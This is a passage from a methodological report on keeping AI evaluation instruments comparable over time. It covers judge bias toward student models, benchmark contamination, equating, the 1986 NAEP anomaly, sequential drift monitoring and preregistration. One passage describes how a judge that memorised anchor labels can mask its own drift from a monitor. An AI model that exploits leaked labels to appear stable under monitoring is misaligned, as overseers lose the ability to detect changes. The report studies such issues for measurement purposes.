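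Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students in every case:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
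| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate student. It is therefore not enough to avoid a judge that wrote the training data directly, and developers seldom publish the full history of their data. The bias also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and no share seemed small enough to be safe. It was much weaker (5.2%) when students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating its answers.

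The judges' bias toward their students did not seem to depend on recognising the students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But the students' styles were distinctive enough for a small classifier to identify which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. This test used Gemini 2.0 as the judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

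Most of these experiments lack human verdicts, so they show that the judges disagree but not which one is wrong. A smaller test used human verdicts on comparisons between student models of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and other models. GPT-4's error rate in favour of its student models was 17.8 points higher than its error rate against them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but changing its prompt didn't help. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so some of the 17.8-point gap might reflect a general bias toward long or well-formatted answers.

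All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges. But the mechanism is a particular concern for anyone who freezes a popular judge, because more and more of the models it grades may have trained on its answers.

### Probes tested on their own training data

A linear probe can overfit its training data because it has so many weights. If it takes 4,000 activations as input and trains on 1,000 prompts, there are nearly always weights that separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The probe's accuracy on its training prompts is therefore little evidence that it has learned anything useful.

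If some of a probe's training prompts also appear in the test set, they inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose a probe classifies 75% of new prompts and 100% of its training prompts correctly. If training prompts make up 20% of the test set, the measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. The overlap can arise long after the probe is frozen, for example when a team extends its test set with a public collection that includes some of the training prompts.

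Comparing the hashes of individual prompts reveals only exact copies. It misses prompts made from the same template and excerpts from the same conversation, which can inflate the result almost as much. It is safer to keep whole sources or topics apart, as Tsatsos did with XSTest.

### A fixed judge and new answers

Even an uncontaminated judge can become less accurate when the material it scores changes. Suppose a judge scores bad conversations correctly but scores good ones one point too low. If the share of good conversations rises from 20% to 80%, its average error rises from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The instrument has not drifted, because the judge would still give any particular conversation the same score, but its agreement with people has fallen.

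Singh and colleagues tested whether judges trained on older models' responses can grade those of newer, stronger models. The weaker group included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt. The stronger group included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 42–50% of the same problems. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, and a judge got credit only if it picked the correct one in both presentation orders.

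Three judges were each trained with three methods, and all nine resulting judges were less accurate on the stronger models' responses than on the weaker models'. When judges were trained on the stronger models' responses instead, eight of nine were more accurate on those than on the weaker models'. Familiarity with the responses therefore affected accuracy, whether or not the stronger models' mistakes were also harder to spot.

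Retraining on the stronger models' responses improved all nine judges' accuracy on such responses, by up to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the old responses fell little, and for some judges it rose. A team that retrains its judge can therefore use it to regrade older models' saved answers, so that every score comes from the same version. The study covered only fine-tuned judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The accuracy of larger general-purpose models, which most evaluators use as judges, may change differently as newer models appear.

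The prompt can also become outdated. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied judges that scored online shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. As each judge scored 500 conversation turns, they used human scores to revise its prompt up to six times. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations. They didn't revise the prompt again until turn 265, so in between they were testing a frozen prompt on a different mix of conversations.

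The table compares the average error of three tuned prompts with that of the original, untuned prompt on the same turns. The figures are medians from runs that began with low-scoring conversations.

| Judge | Method of tuning | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rewriting the rubric | 54.3% lower | 8.4% higher | 31.8% lower |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rewriting the prompt, then choosing examples | 50.6% lower | 20.5% lower | 27.0% lower |
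| Gemma 4 | Adding rules and examples | 58.7% lower | 31.3% lower | 51.0% lower |

The tuned prompts lost much of their advantage when the material changed, and the rewritten rubric did worse than the untuned prompt. Later revisions recovered part of the loss. Kleinkop and colleagues present this as evidence that fixed judges come to agree less with people, but the untuned prompt did not get worse. Their figures imply that its average error fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 points with GPT-5.4-nano after the change and stayed near 0.9 with Gemma 4. The results are better evidence that a prompt tuned closely to one set of cases can fail on the next set.

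Six prompt revisions in 500 turns can leave a study with scores from seven versions of the instrument, a problem the error rates don't measure. The experiment also assumed that an accurate human score would be available immediately after every turn, which few teams could afford.

### Public, private or refreshed items

The longer a public benchmark stays frozen, the more comparable results accumulate, but the more time its answers have to spread into training data. SWE-bench Verified was 18 months old when OpenAI dropped it. Benchmark owners can slow the spread in several ways, but most of them make scores harder to compare or check.

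The easiest protection is a canary string, a long random code that the owner puts in every file of the benchmark. (It is unrelated to the identity canaries that teams use to monitor hosted judges.) Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. The code also helps detect contamination, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. The items stay public and unchanged, so scores remain comparable and outsiders can still check the benchmark.

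However, the code works only if developers filter their data for it, and it can't catch a copy, translation or discussion of an item that omits it. It would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes were in the projects' public files before anyone built the benchmark. OpenAI also suggests putting public benchmarks behind a password, which keeps out programs that collect training data from the web until somebody posts an unprotected copy.

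A private test set gives stronger protection, and the owner can keep it frozen for years without losing comparability, but outsiders can't check the items for errors. A salted hash lets the owner prove later that the items never changed, but not that the answers are correct. Writing private items from scratch is expensive. OpenAI's GDPVal uses tasks by experts in various professions and has trained reviewers grade the results. Even a private set loses some secrecy when evaluators test a hosted model, because they have to send the questions to the company that runs it.

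Refreshing the items means regularly replacing them with new ones that the latest models can't have trained on. Anyone can inspect the old items once they are retired, but scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable. If a model gets 80% on last year's questions and 74% on this year's, either the old questions leaked or the new ones are harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set existed can help tell which explanation is right. If its score also falls by six points, the new questions are probably harder.

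A frozen judge gives developers a fixed target, and they may learn to satisfy its peculiarities instead of improving their work. Refreshing the items doesn't fix this. Zhang and Yang tested for the problem by having a model revise 40 proposals over six rounds with a judge's feedback, and the scores rose by 0.30 SD. They then had judges from another model family compare 20 of these proposals with versions revised without the first judge's feedback, to check whether the revisions had merely suited that judge. The proposals revised with feedback scored 0.06 SD higher, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.30, so there was no sign that the revisions suited only the first judge. The test could have missed a small effect, and six rounds are few compared with the months a developer may spend training a model against a popular judge.

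For benchmark items, a sensible compromise is to write one large set, split it at random and publish only half. Outsiders can check the public half for errors, which are probably about as common in the private half. The owner can freeze both halves. Because the random split makes them about equally difficult, a much higher score on the public half is evidence that the model was exposed to those items. With 500 items in each half, a model that scores 84% on the public half and 75% on the private half has a gap of nine points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. A leak that raised the public score by only a few points would be hard to detect. The owner should use the private half sparingly to keep it secret.

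## How can scores from two versions of an instrument be compared?

A team that replaces its judge or revises its benchmark can compare old and new scores only if both versions have scored some of the same outputs or models. The safest method is to rescore everything with the new version. If that costs too much, the team can rescore a sample and estimate how far the scores have shifted, but this works well only if the new version ranks outputs or models in much the same order as the old one. Exam boards have long dealt with this problem, because they set new questions every year and want marks to be comparable from year to year.

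### Common questions and old papers

Suppose last year's pupils averaged 30 points on version A of a test, and this year's pupils averaged 33 on version B. This year's pupils may be better, or version B may be easier. To find out which, exam boards can put some of the same questions in both versions. If both groups average 9 out of 15 on the shared questions, they are probably about equally able, so version B is about three points easier.

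Exam researchers call the conversion of scores from one version to another equating. The simplest kind subtracts a constant, here three points. Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. If the two groups are equally able, a score y on version B corresponds to

x = μ_A + (σ_A/σ_B)·(y − μ_B)

on version A, where μ is the average score on a version and σ is the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 6 on version A and 5 on version B, a score of 38 on version B corresponds to 30 + (6/5)·5 = 36 on version A.

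Common items can also link a benchmark to a larger version of itself. Zhang and Yang cite a 2026 paper by Habba and colleagues, *Growing Pains*, that extends benchmarks using fixed-parameter calibration. In the simplest form of this method, each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the model passes the item with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Researchers give some models both the old and the new items. They keep the difficulties of the old items fixed, use them to estimate the models' abilities, and then use those abilities to estimate the difficulties of the new items. For example, if models with an ability of 1 pass a new item 27% of the time, its difficulty is 2. Later models can take only the new items and still get a score on the old scale. But if the old items have leaked, researchers will overestimate the first models' abilities and therefore the difficulties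 of the new items. Later models that do well on the new items will then get scores that are too high.

Human graders can become stricter or more lenient even if the test stays the same, and Sunkavalli lists this drift among the well-documented problems of essay marking. An exam board can check for it by mixing some of last year's essays, without their old marks, into this year's pile. Suppose this year's average is four points lower than last year's. If the old essays also score four points lower than before, stricter marking explains the whole fall. If they score only one point lower, the other three points need a different explanation. The team with the 500 questions used the same method when it had its June judge mark the March answers.

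### The US reading test of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) regularly tests a sample of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1986 results showed that reading scores had fallen steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials found this hard to believe, because the 13-year-olds' scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and other reading tests had shown no similar decline. The officials postponed publication and looked for an error.

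NAEP had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described plans to change the definition of the eligible ages, test four subjects, and replace three testing periods in the school year with one in the spring. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not an effect of such changes. It also concluded that nobody could estimate the effect from the existing data, because that would have required comparable pupils to take the test under both sets of conditions.

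The *Report of the Technical Review Panel on the 1986 Reading Anomaly* came from a panel of 15 experts who disagreed about why scores had dropped. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of them blamed the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which might have hurt weaker readers especially. The gap between low and high scorers had widened, which NAEP's first review had missed because it looked only at averages. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that schools had harmed weaker readers by moving away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

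A bridge study uses both versions of an instrument to measure the same objects or comparable ones. NAEP ran one in 1988, giving the 1984 and 1986 tests to a sample of pupils in the same year so that a change in pupils' reading between years could not explain a difference in scores. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarised the findings: reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. The steep falls first reported for 1986 probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context that year. Zwick and colleagues did not fully understand even the corrected results, and NAEP again withheld the 1986 scores.

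The common questions failed to link the two versions because the order and surroundings of a question affect how pupils answer it. The questions' wording had not changed, so comparing hashes of them would not have revealed the problem. The same can happen when evaluators move a benchmark's items into new testing software, as METR found with its time horizons.

The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. But a test that never changes will eventually stop matching what schools teach, so NAEP runs two national assessments, one to measure progress over time and one that it can update.

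### Auditing a new judge

Bridge studies are easier with stored outputs than with pupils. A pupil who takes two versions of a test may get tired or remember questions, but a stored answer stays the same however many judges mark it. Zhang and Yang propose a small bridge study of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. Both versions score an anchor set from the team's own domain. In their own study, this consisted of 48 research proposals: 12 sound ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The team then asks these questions in order:

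| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell objects apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | τ between versions is lower than τ between two runs of either version | Rescore the old objects, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree about acceptance for more than 10% of objects | Calibrate the old scores |

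Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, divided by the standard deviation within those groups. It was 3.17 for Qwen 3.6 and 3.92 for Gemma 4, but only 0.24 for Mistral 3.2. The share of identical scores is a more reliable sign of a collapse like Mistral's than separation is. Mistral's separation fell below 0.30 in only 51% of Zhang and Yang's resamples of the anchors, but 93% of its scores on the wider pool were identical.

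For a healthy judge, 16 to 24 anchors usually led to the same diagnosis as all 48, as long as they included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang picked eight anchors without regard to quality, they couldn't calculate the separation in 62% of draws. They also recommend a larger check when a result is close to a threshold. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about acceptance for 12.5% of the anchors, just above the limit, and in smaller samples of anchors the disagreement was often below it. On 220 other proposals, the disagreement was 33%, clearly above the limit.

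Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing data from the three open-weight upgrades, so their fit to those upgrades is weak evidence that they work. They then applied them unchanged to the GPT pair and to DeepSeek's v4-flash and v4-pro. In both cases the new judge still separated sound from flawed proposals well, but it disagreed with the old judge often enough about which proposals to accept that it needed calibration.

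However, these two tests used only the thresholds for separation and acceptance, not the comparison of rankings. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. A team following the table literally would have rescored the proposals instead of calibrating. The same is true of the Qwen upgrade, which Zhang and Yang treat as mainly a change of origin. A small drop in τ may not justify rescoring, so a team should decide beforehand how much reordering it can accept. A team that uses the scores to select the top 30% can accept less reordering than one that only reports an average.

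### What recalibration can and can't repair

In the example of proposals A and B, swapping a judge's weights for soundness and novelty lowered A's score from 6.8 to 5.2 and raised B's from 5.9 to 7.1. Subtracting 0.2 from the old scores makes the averages match. But the corrected scores are 6.6 for A and 5.7 for B, which leaves A 1.4 points too high and B 1.4 points too low.

A more flexible correction does not help if it is increasing, meaning that a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. Any increasing correction h makes h(6.8) greater than h(5.9), so A stays ahead of B, but the new judge scores B higher. A decreasing correction would order this pair correctly but reverse every pair whose order had not changed. Zhang and Yang prove that if two versions weight the criteria in different proportions, any sufficiently varied set of objects contains some pairs whose order changes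 and some whose order does not. No monotone correction, increasing or decreasing, can then reproduce the new ranking.

They also registered a test of the simplest useful correction, a straight line:

s_new ≈ γ·s_old + δ

They fitted γ and δ to 24 anchors and required the line to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The line failed this test for both pairs they tried. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the other direction. For Gemma, the fitted line was 2.5·s_old − 11.67, which converts an old score of 4 to −1.67. The old Gemma judge had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate the slope reliably.

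More representative anchors helped with the average. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line to 80 random proposals from the wider pool, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, which now scored weak proposals more strictly and strong ones more leniently, the line still missed the two-thirds target in 77% of draws.

Whether calibration is worthwhile depends on how a team uses the scores. For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang fitted an increasing curve to the anchors and applied it to the 220 other proposals. This reduced disagreement about the acceptance mark from 33% to 19%, but it didn't change the overlap between the old and new judges' top 30%, because an increasing curve keeps the old scores in the same order. A team that selects the best candidates has to rescore at least those near the cutoff.

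### Detecting a shift with 20 essays and correcting it with 100

Sunkavalli tested detection and correction on the Portuguese essays, using the five pairs of judges whose severity had changed by 19 to 133 points. This exploratory work was not part of the registered plan.

To detect a shift, both versions mark the same m essays. The team subtracts each essay's old score from its new one and divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error:

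t = d̄ / (s/√m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. The test needs no human scores. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and it raised a false alarm 4–6% of the time when nothing had changed. The fifth shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays to detect. If s is 60 points, for example, the standard error is 13 points with 20 essays and 6 with 100, so a 19-point shift gives a t of 1.4 or 3.2, respectively. Significance at the 5% level requires a t of about 2.

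Monitoring agreement with human scores is less efficient. With 20 essays, quadratic weighted kappa detected even the largest shift, 133 points between versions of Claude Sonnet, only 77% of the time. Kappa also doesn't give the size or direction of a shift, and the team needs both to correct it.

A team that wants to match a human standard needs human scores. Sunkavalli fitted several corrections to 100 human-scored essays and measured the remaining error on 400 others. The figures below are root-mean-square errors on the 0–1,000 scale, averaged over the judges.

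| Correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add a constant | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

Equipercentile equating maps each judge score to the human score at the same percentile, so the judge's median becomes the human median. It did worse than adding a constant because it overfitted the 100 essays. Estimating the constant from only ten essays reduced the error to 167, and using 30 reduced it to 162.

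Correcting scores by a constant removes only the error that all essays share, so most of the error remains. Amazon's Nova Lite, for example, had a root-mean-square error of 216 points and scored essays 148 points too low on average. Removing that average perfectly would still leave an error of √(216² − 148²), or about 157 points. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally failed 56% of all the essays it marked wrongly and passed 1% wrongly. After correction, these shares were 10% and 16%, so about one in four pass-or-fail decisions was still wrong.

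A constant also works badly if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the essay. Compared with people, the judges were harder on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with a second person's marks. Using the same person's marks for both steps would have exaggerated the pattern, because essays with unusually high marks have often been marked too generously.

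Correction works much better for group averages. If a school switched judges from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' average score would drop by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. When Sunkavalli corrected each version separately using 100 human-scored essays, the false decline averaged 0.1 points, and in 95% of simulations it was within 13 points of zero.

### Has the product got worse, or has the judge changed?

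These checks assume that the team knows when the judge changed. A company that monitors a live product with a hosted judge may not know, so it has to keep testing for changes. In a common approach that Li describes, the company runs a z-test at the 5% level after each new observation, comparing the judge's recent scores on anchors with a baseline. In simulations where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chat responses and 67% for summaries.

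Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as trying many instruments does. With 27 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. Each of Li's simulations contained about 240 anchor observations. The tests overlapped, so they were not independent, but there were enough of them to make a false alarm likely.

#### Betting on the anchor gap

Li replaces the repeated tests with a series of bets. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. If the judge gives it a score y and people gave it h, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

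g = (y − h + 1)/2

This is 0.5 when the judge and people agree and lower when the judge is stricter. The baseline q is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set, so a judge that has always been stricter than people does not trigger an alarm.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each anchor that the judge has become stricter. The result of each bet, called an e-value, multiplies the gambler's wealth:

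e = 1 + λ·(q − g)

The size of the bet, λ, can depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge has not changed, g averages q, so e averages 1 and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c units. The company can therefore check the wealth after every anchor without the false-alarm rate exceeding 1/c.

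Li places two bets on each scoring criterion, or rubric, one in each direction. With R rubrics and an allowed false-alarm rate of α, the alarm goes off when any of the 2R bets reaches a wealth of 2R/α, which is 100 for five rubrics and α = 0.1.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and a stricter judge now produces a gap of 0.42 on every anchor, which means it scores 0.16 below people. With a baseline of 0.50, the largest allowed bet is 2, because a larger one could make the wealth negative. Each anchor then gives

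e = 1 + 2·(0.50 − 0.42) = 1.16

After 31 anchors, the wealth is 1.16^31, or 99.6. The 32nd raises it to 115.5 and sets off the alarm. If the judge rescores one anchor after every five product items, the alarm comes after about 160 product items.

Real gaps vary, which slows the growth. If the gaps alternated between 0.22 and 0.62, the average would still be 0.42, but each pair of anchors would multiply the wealth by only 1.56 × 0.76, or about 1.19, and the alarm would take more than 50 anchors to go off. Li's program also has to learn from earlier gaps how much to bet, while this example starts with the largest possible bet.

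#### Deciding what to blame

A second set of bets monitors the product's own scores for a decline. A stricter judge can set off this alarm too, so Li combines the two alarms using a waiting period of W items:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, alone, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

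With W = 300, for example, the verdict is "judge" if the product alarm comes at item 900 and the anchor alarm at item 1,050. If the anchor alarm came at item 1,250 instead, the verdict would be "system". The verdict is also "judge" when the product really gets worse at about the same time as the judge changes, so the company can't conclude the product is fine until it has recalibrated the judge and checked again.

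Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 chat responses or summaries, with a change after item 300. In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and set W to 50. The table shows the verdicts from 60 runs in which only the judge changed.

| | 200 anchors, one every 5 items | 50 anchors, one every 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses | 60 judge, 0 system | 12 judge, 48 system |
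| Summaries | 55 judge, 5 system | 2 judge, 58 system |

With too few anchors, the method detected the judge's change but usually attributed it to the product, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. Rescoring anchors a quarter as often makes evidence of a change in the judge build up much more slowly. In the worked example, rescoring 32 anchors would take 640 items instead of 160. A company that makes its product monitoring more sensitive therefore needs to rescore anchors more often too.

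The real changes were harder to detect. With 200 anchors, the method detected the upgrade from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chat responses and 50 of 60 on summaries, and raised no false alarms about the product. With 50 anchors, it detected the upgrade in only four of 60 runs on each. False product alarms were unlikely in this test because the newer judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

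Li also tested a stricter prompt, which was a better challenge because it lowered the product's scores. With W = 50, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chat responses and five of 120 on summaries. With W = 300, these numbers fell to ten and zero. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product, which the rule leaves for later by design. A longer waiting period takes little computing, but it delays the response to a real decline.

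In 60 runs without any change, the method raised only two false alarms about the judge. Li also tried a classical method, the Page–Hinkley detector, and tuned it on separate streams. It kept false alarms to 8% on chat responses but detected the Gemini upgrade in only 8% of runs. The results are encouraging, but the 60 runs reused the same 1,498 items and the same few judge changes, so they don't show how well Li's method would work on 60 different upgrades.

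Li's guarantee also depends on an accurate baseline. Li calculated the baseline from stored scores and used the same scores to simulate an unchanged judge. A hosted judge may give slightly different scores when it marks the anchors again, so its true average gap may differ from the baseline. Over a very long period, even a small error in the baseline could make the wealth grow until it sets off a false alarm. Running the judge several times on the anchors before monitoring begins reduces this risk.

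### Where anchors can mislead

Anchors show how a judge scores material similar to the anchors. An audit on code, for example, would have missed Mistral's collapse on proposals. The anchors also have to be scored with the same rubric as the material being compared. When Sunkavalli had judges give the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, the judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 SD. A correction fitted with one rubric could therefore make scores from another less accurate.

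A change that affects only one topic is easy to miss. If a judge becomes stricter only on code, and code makes up a tenth of the anchors, the average gap moves only a tenth as much as the gap on code. Li combines all topics because separate bets for each would need more anchors and a higher threshold. A company that cares especially about one topic could use a separate anchor set for that topic.

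Leaks are more dangerous because they can make a changed judge look stable. Suppose a new judge scores 0.10 lower than people do but learned the human labels for 40% of the anchors in training. If it repeats those labels, its average on the anchors is only 0.06 lower. With a baseline of 0.50 and bets of 2, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.06 instead of 1.10, so the alarm comes at the 80th anchor instead of the 49th. An alarm is therefore still good evidence that the judge has changed, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it hasn't. Teams should keep anchors and their labels private, and never include the labels in requests to a hosted judge.

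The human standard can also change. If people come to value short answers more, the old labels will be too high for long ones, and a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. But the people who relabel them may be stricter than the original graders, so relabelling needs its own bridge study, in which the team keeps both sets of labels for the same items and measures the difference before replacing any anchors.

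Linking each new judge directly to the same human-scored anchors is better than linking it only to the previous judge. If each link has an independent standard error of 6 points, a chain of links has a standard error of 6 × √4, or 12 points, after four changes of judge. A direct link still has a standard error of 6 points, as long as the anchors remain private and people would still give them the same scores.

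## When may a registered plan be changed?

Researchers may change a registered plan at any time if they record the change. If they make it before anyone has seen a result it could affect, the study still tests the original prediction. Otherwise, they can report the result only as a finding that needs testing again on new data.

To register a plan, researchers write down their hypotheses, measurements and analysis before they start, and deposit them on a website that records the date. This practice, usually called preregistration, separates confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns worth testing later. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also assess the plan before the results exist. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

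### The case for registering, and the objections

Preregistration reached language research late. When van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive, they found only four papers that mentioned it. They argue that researchers who settle the details after seeing the data make many small choices that each seem reasonable, and readers can't tell how many other choices would have given a different answer. Registered reports also make negative results as likely to appear as positive ones, and let reviewers correct a faulty design before anyone runs the experiment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept changes to a plan as long as the final paper describes and explains each one.

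Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between the invented philosophers Zeny, who favours registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's example of exploratory work is a study that found a multilingual model transferred knowledge best between structurally similar languages. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which differences between languages would matter. Zeny answers that exploratory work doesn't need a registered plan. Socart objects that if registered studies earn more trust, supervisors will steer their students away from exploring. Zeny would welcome that, but this seems too hasty, because somebody has to find the patterns that confirmatory studies test.

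Socart also worries that waiting for reviewers to approve a plan could take more time than it saves, because language researchers can run experiments and correct each other's mistakes quickly. Zeny points out that experiments on large models are expensive, which makes early criticism more valuable. The objection is strongest against registered reports, since an ordinary registration only needs a third party to timestamp a document. Søgaard and colleagues assume throughout that reviewers assess the plan.

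The objection that researchers can look at the data before they register is harder to answer. Socart imagines Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries. He has two hypotheses, that compassion resides in the heart and that reason resides in the brain. After looking at the soldiers, he registers only the second, then "tests" it on the same men. The registration date is genuine, but the registration proves nothing because he had already seen the data. Zeny suggests registering before collecting the data, but most language studies reuse existing datasets. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem, because anyone can run a public model on a benchmark in an afternoon and then register a prediction.

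Søgaard and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should require registration only where a false finding could do serious harm, as in medical or legal decision support, and should let authors reclassify a study as exploratory. By that standard, safety evaluations used to decide whether to release a model would need registered plans, but most prompt comparisons would not.

### Why a pilot should come before the freeze

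People often don't know what they want from a grader until they have read some outputs. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders. The practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. The paper calls this criteria drift. The problem is circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading.

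A team that freezes its rubric before reading any outputs will therefore probably want to change it halfway through the study. It is better to discover the needed changes in a pilot, on items that the main study won't use. The pilot's graders should not see the models' names or average scores, so that they can learn where the rubric fails without learning which model scores best. Jhang took a similar precaution when rewriting the parser.

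*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits preregistration into two forms. Researchers fill in the first before training a predictive model, giving the question, the outcome, the test data and the measure of success. They fill in the second after choosing a final model but before testing it. There they describe the model, state whether anyone has already used the test data, and list what has changed since the first form.

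An earlier study of social media shows why the first form matters. Researchers who predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times could report nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts are shared that often. When they predicted the number of shares instead, they explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the forms in 90-minute sessions, where the task was to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option. One decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would have been better, but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three described steps that involved reusing the test data, which would make the reported accuracy too high.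 Two thought they should be able to keep updating their plans. Five of the six saw benefits in registering, but without a comparison group, the study can't show that the forms improved anyone's results. It does show that filling in a form doesn't guarantee an understanding of its purpose.

### One ambiguous rubric item, three moments

Imagine a team that wants to know whether model B gives sources more often than model A. It registers a plan to collect 300 answers from each and have a judge mark whether an answer "names a source for its main claim". Some answers name a particular document, but others mention only an organisation, as in "according to the World Health Organization". The wording doesn't settle whether these count. The choice will determine the result, although the team doesn't know this yet:

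| What counts as a source | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a particular document | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| A document or an organisation | 60% | 71% | 11 points |

Each difference has a standard error of about four points, so the second reading shows a clear difference and the first does not.

If the team notices the ambiguity in a pilot, before collecting any data for the study, it can simply rewrite the item to say that organisations count, call the new rubric version 1.1 and record the change. It then scores all the study's answers with version 1.1, so the result is confirmatory.

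The pilot may miss the problem. Suppose the team has collected all 600 answers when a colleague, reading 50 of them without the models' names, sees that the item is unclear. If nobody has looked at the pass rates, the team can still write an amendment and have the judge mark all 600 answers with version 1.1. The team's conclusion then rests on version 1.1, and the result remains confirmatory. The team should also report the result under the old wording, so that readers can see how much the change affected it.

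But hiding the names may not be enough. If the colleague recognises model B's style and knows that it often mentions organisations, they can predict which wording will favour it. The log should therefore record what the people who made the change had seen. If they could have guessed the direction of the effect, it is safer to call the result exploratory.

Suppose the judge has applied the strict reading and the team notices the ambiguity only after seeing 42% against 40%. The team may be right that organisations should count, but it might never have re-examined the wording if the first result had been an 11-point gap. The registered version still applies, so the confirmatory finding is no clear difference. The 11-point gap is exploratory, and the team can register version 1.1 and test it on new answers.

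| Time of the change | Version that governs | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | New | Confirmatory |
| After data, but before anyone has seen the affected result | New, applied to all the data | Confirmatory |
| After someone has seen the affected result | Registered | Exploratory under the new version |

A log entry should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, the data that existed at the time, the claims the change affects, and the hash of the new version.

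Outright mistakes need correcting whenever someone finds them. If a reference answer is wrong, the corrected score is the better estimate, even if the error is found after the results are known. But researchers look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a welcome one, so they should report both the original and corrected scores and say when they found the error.

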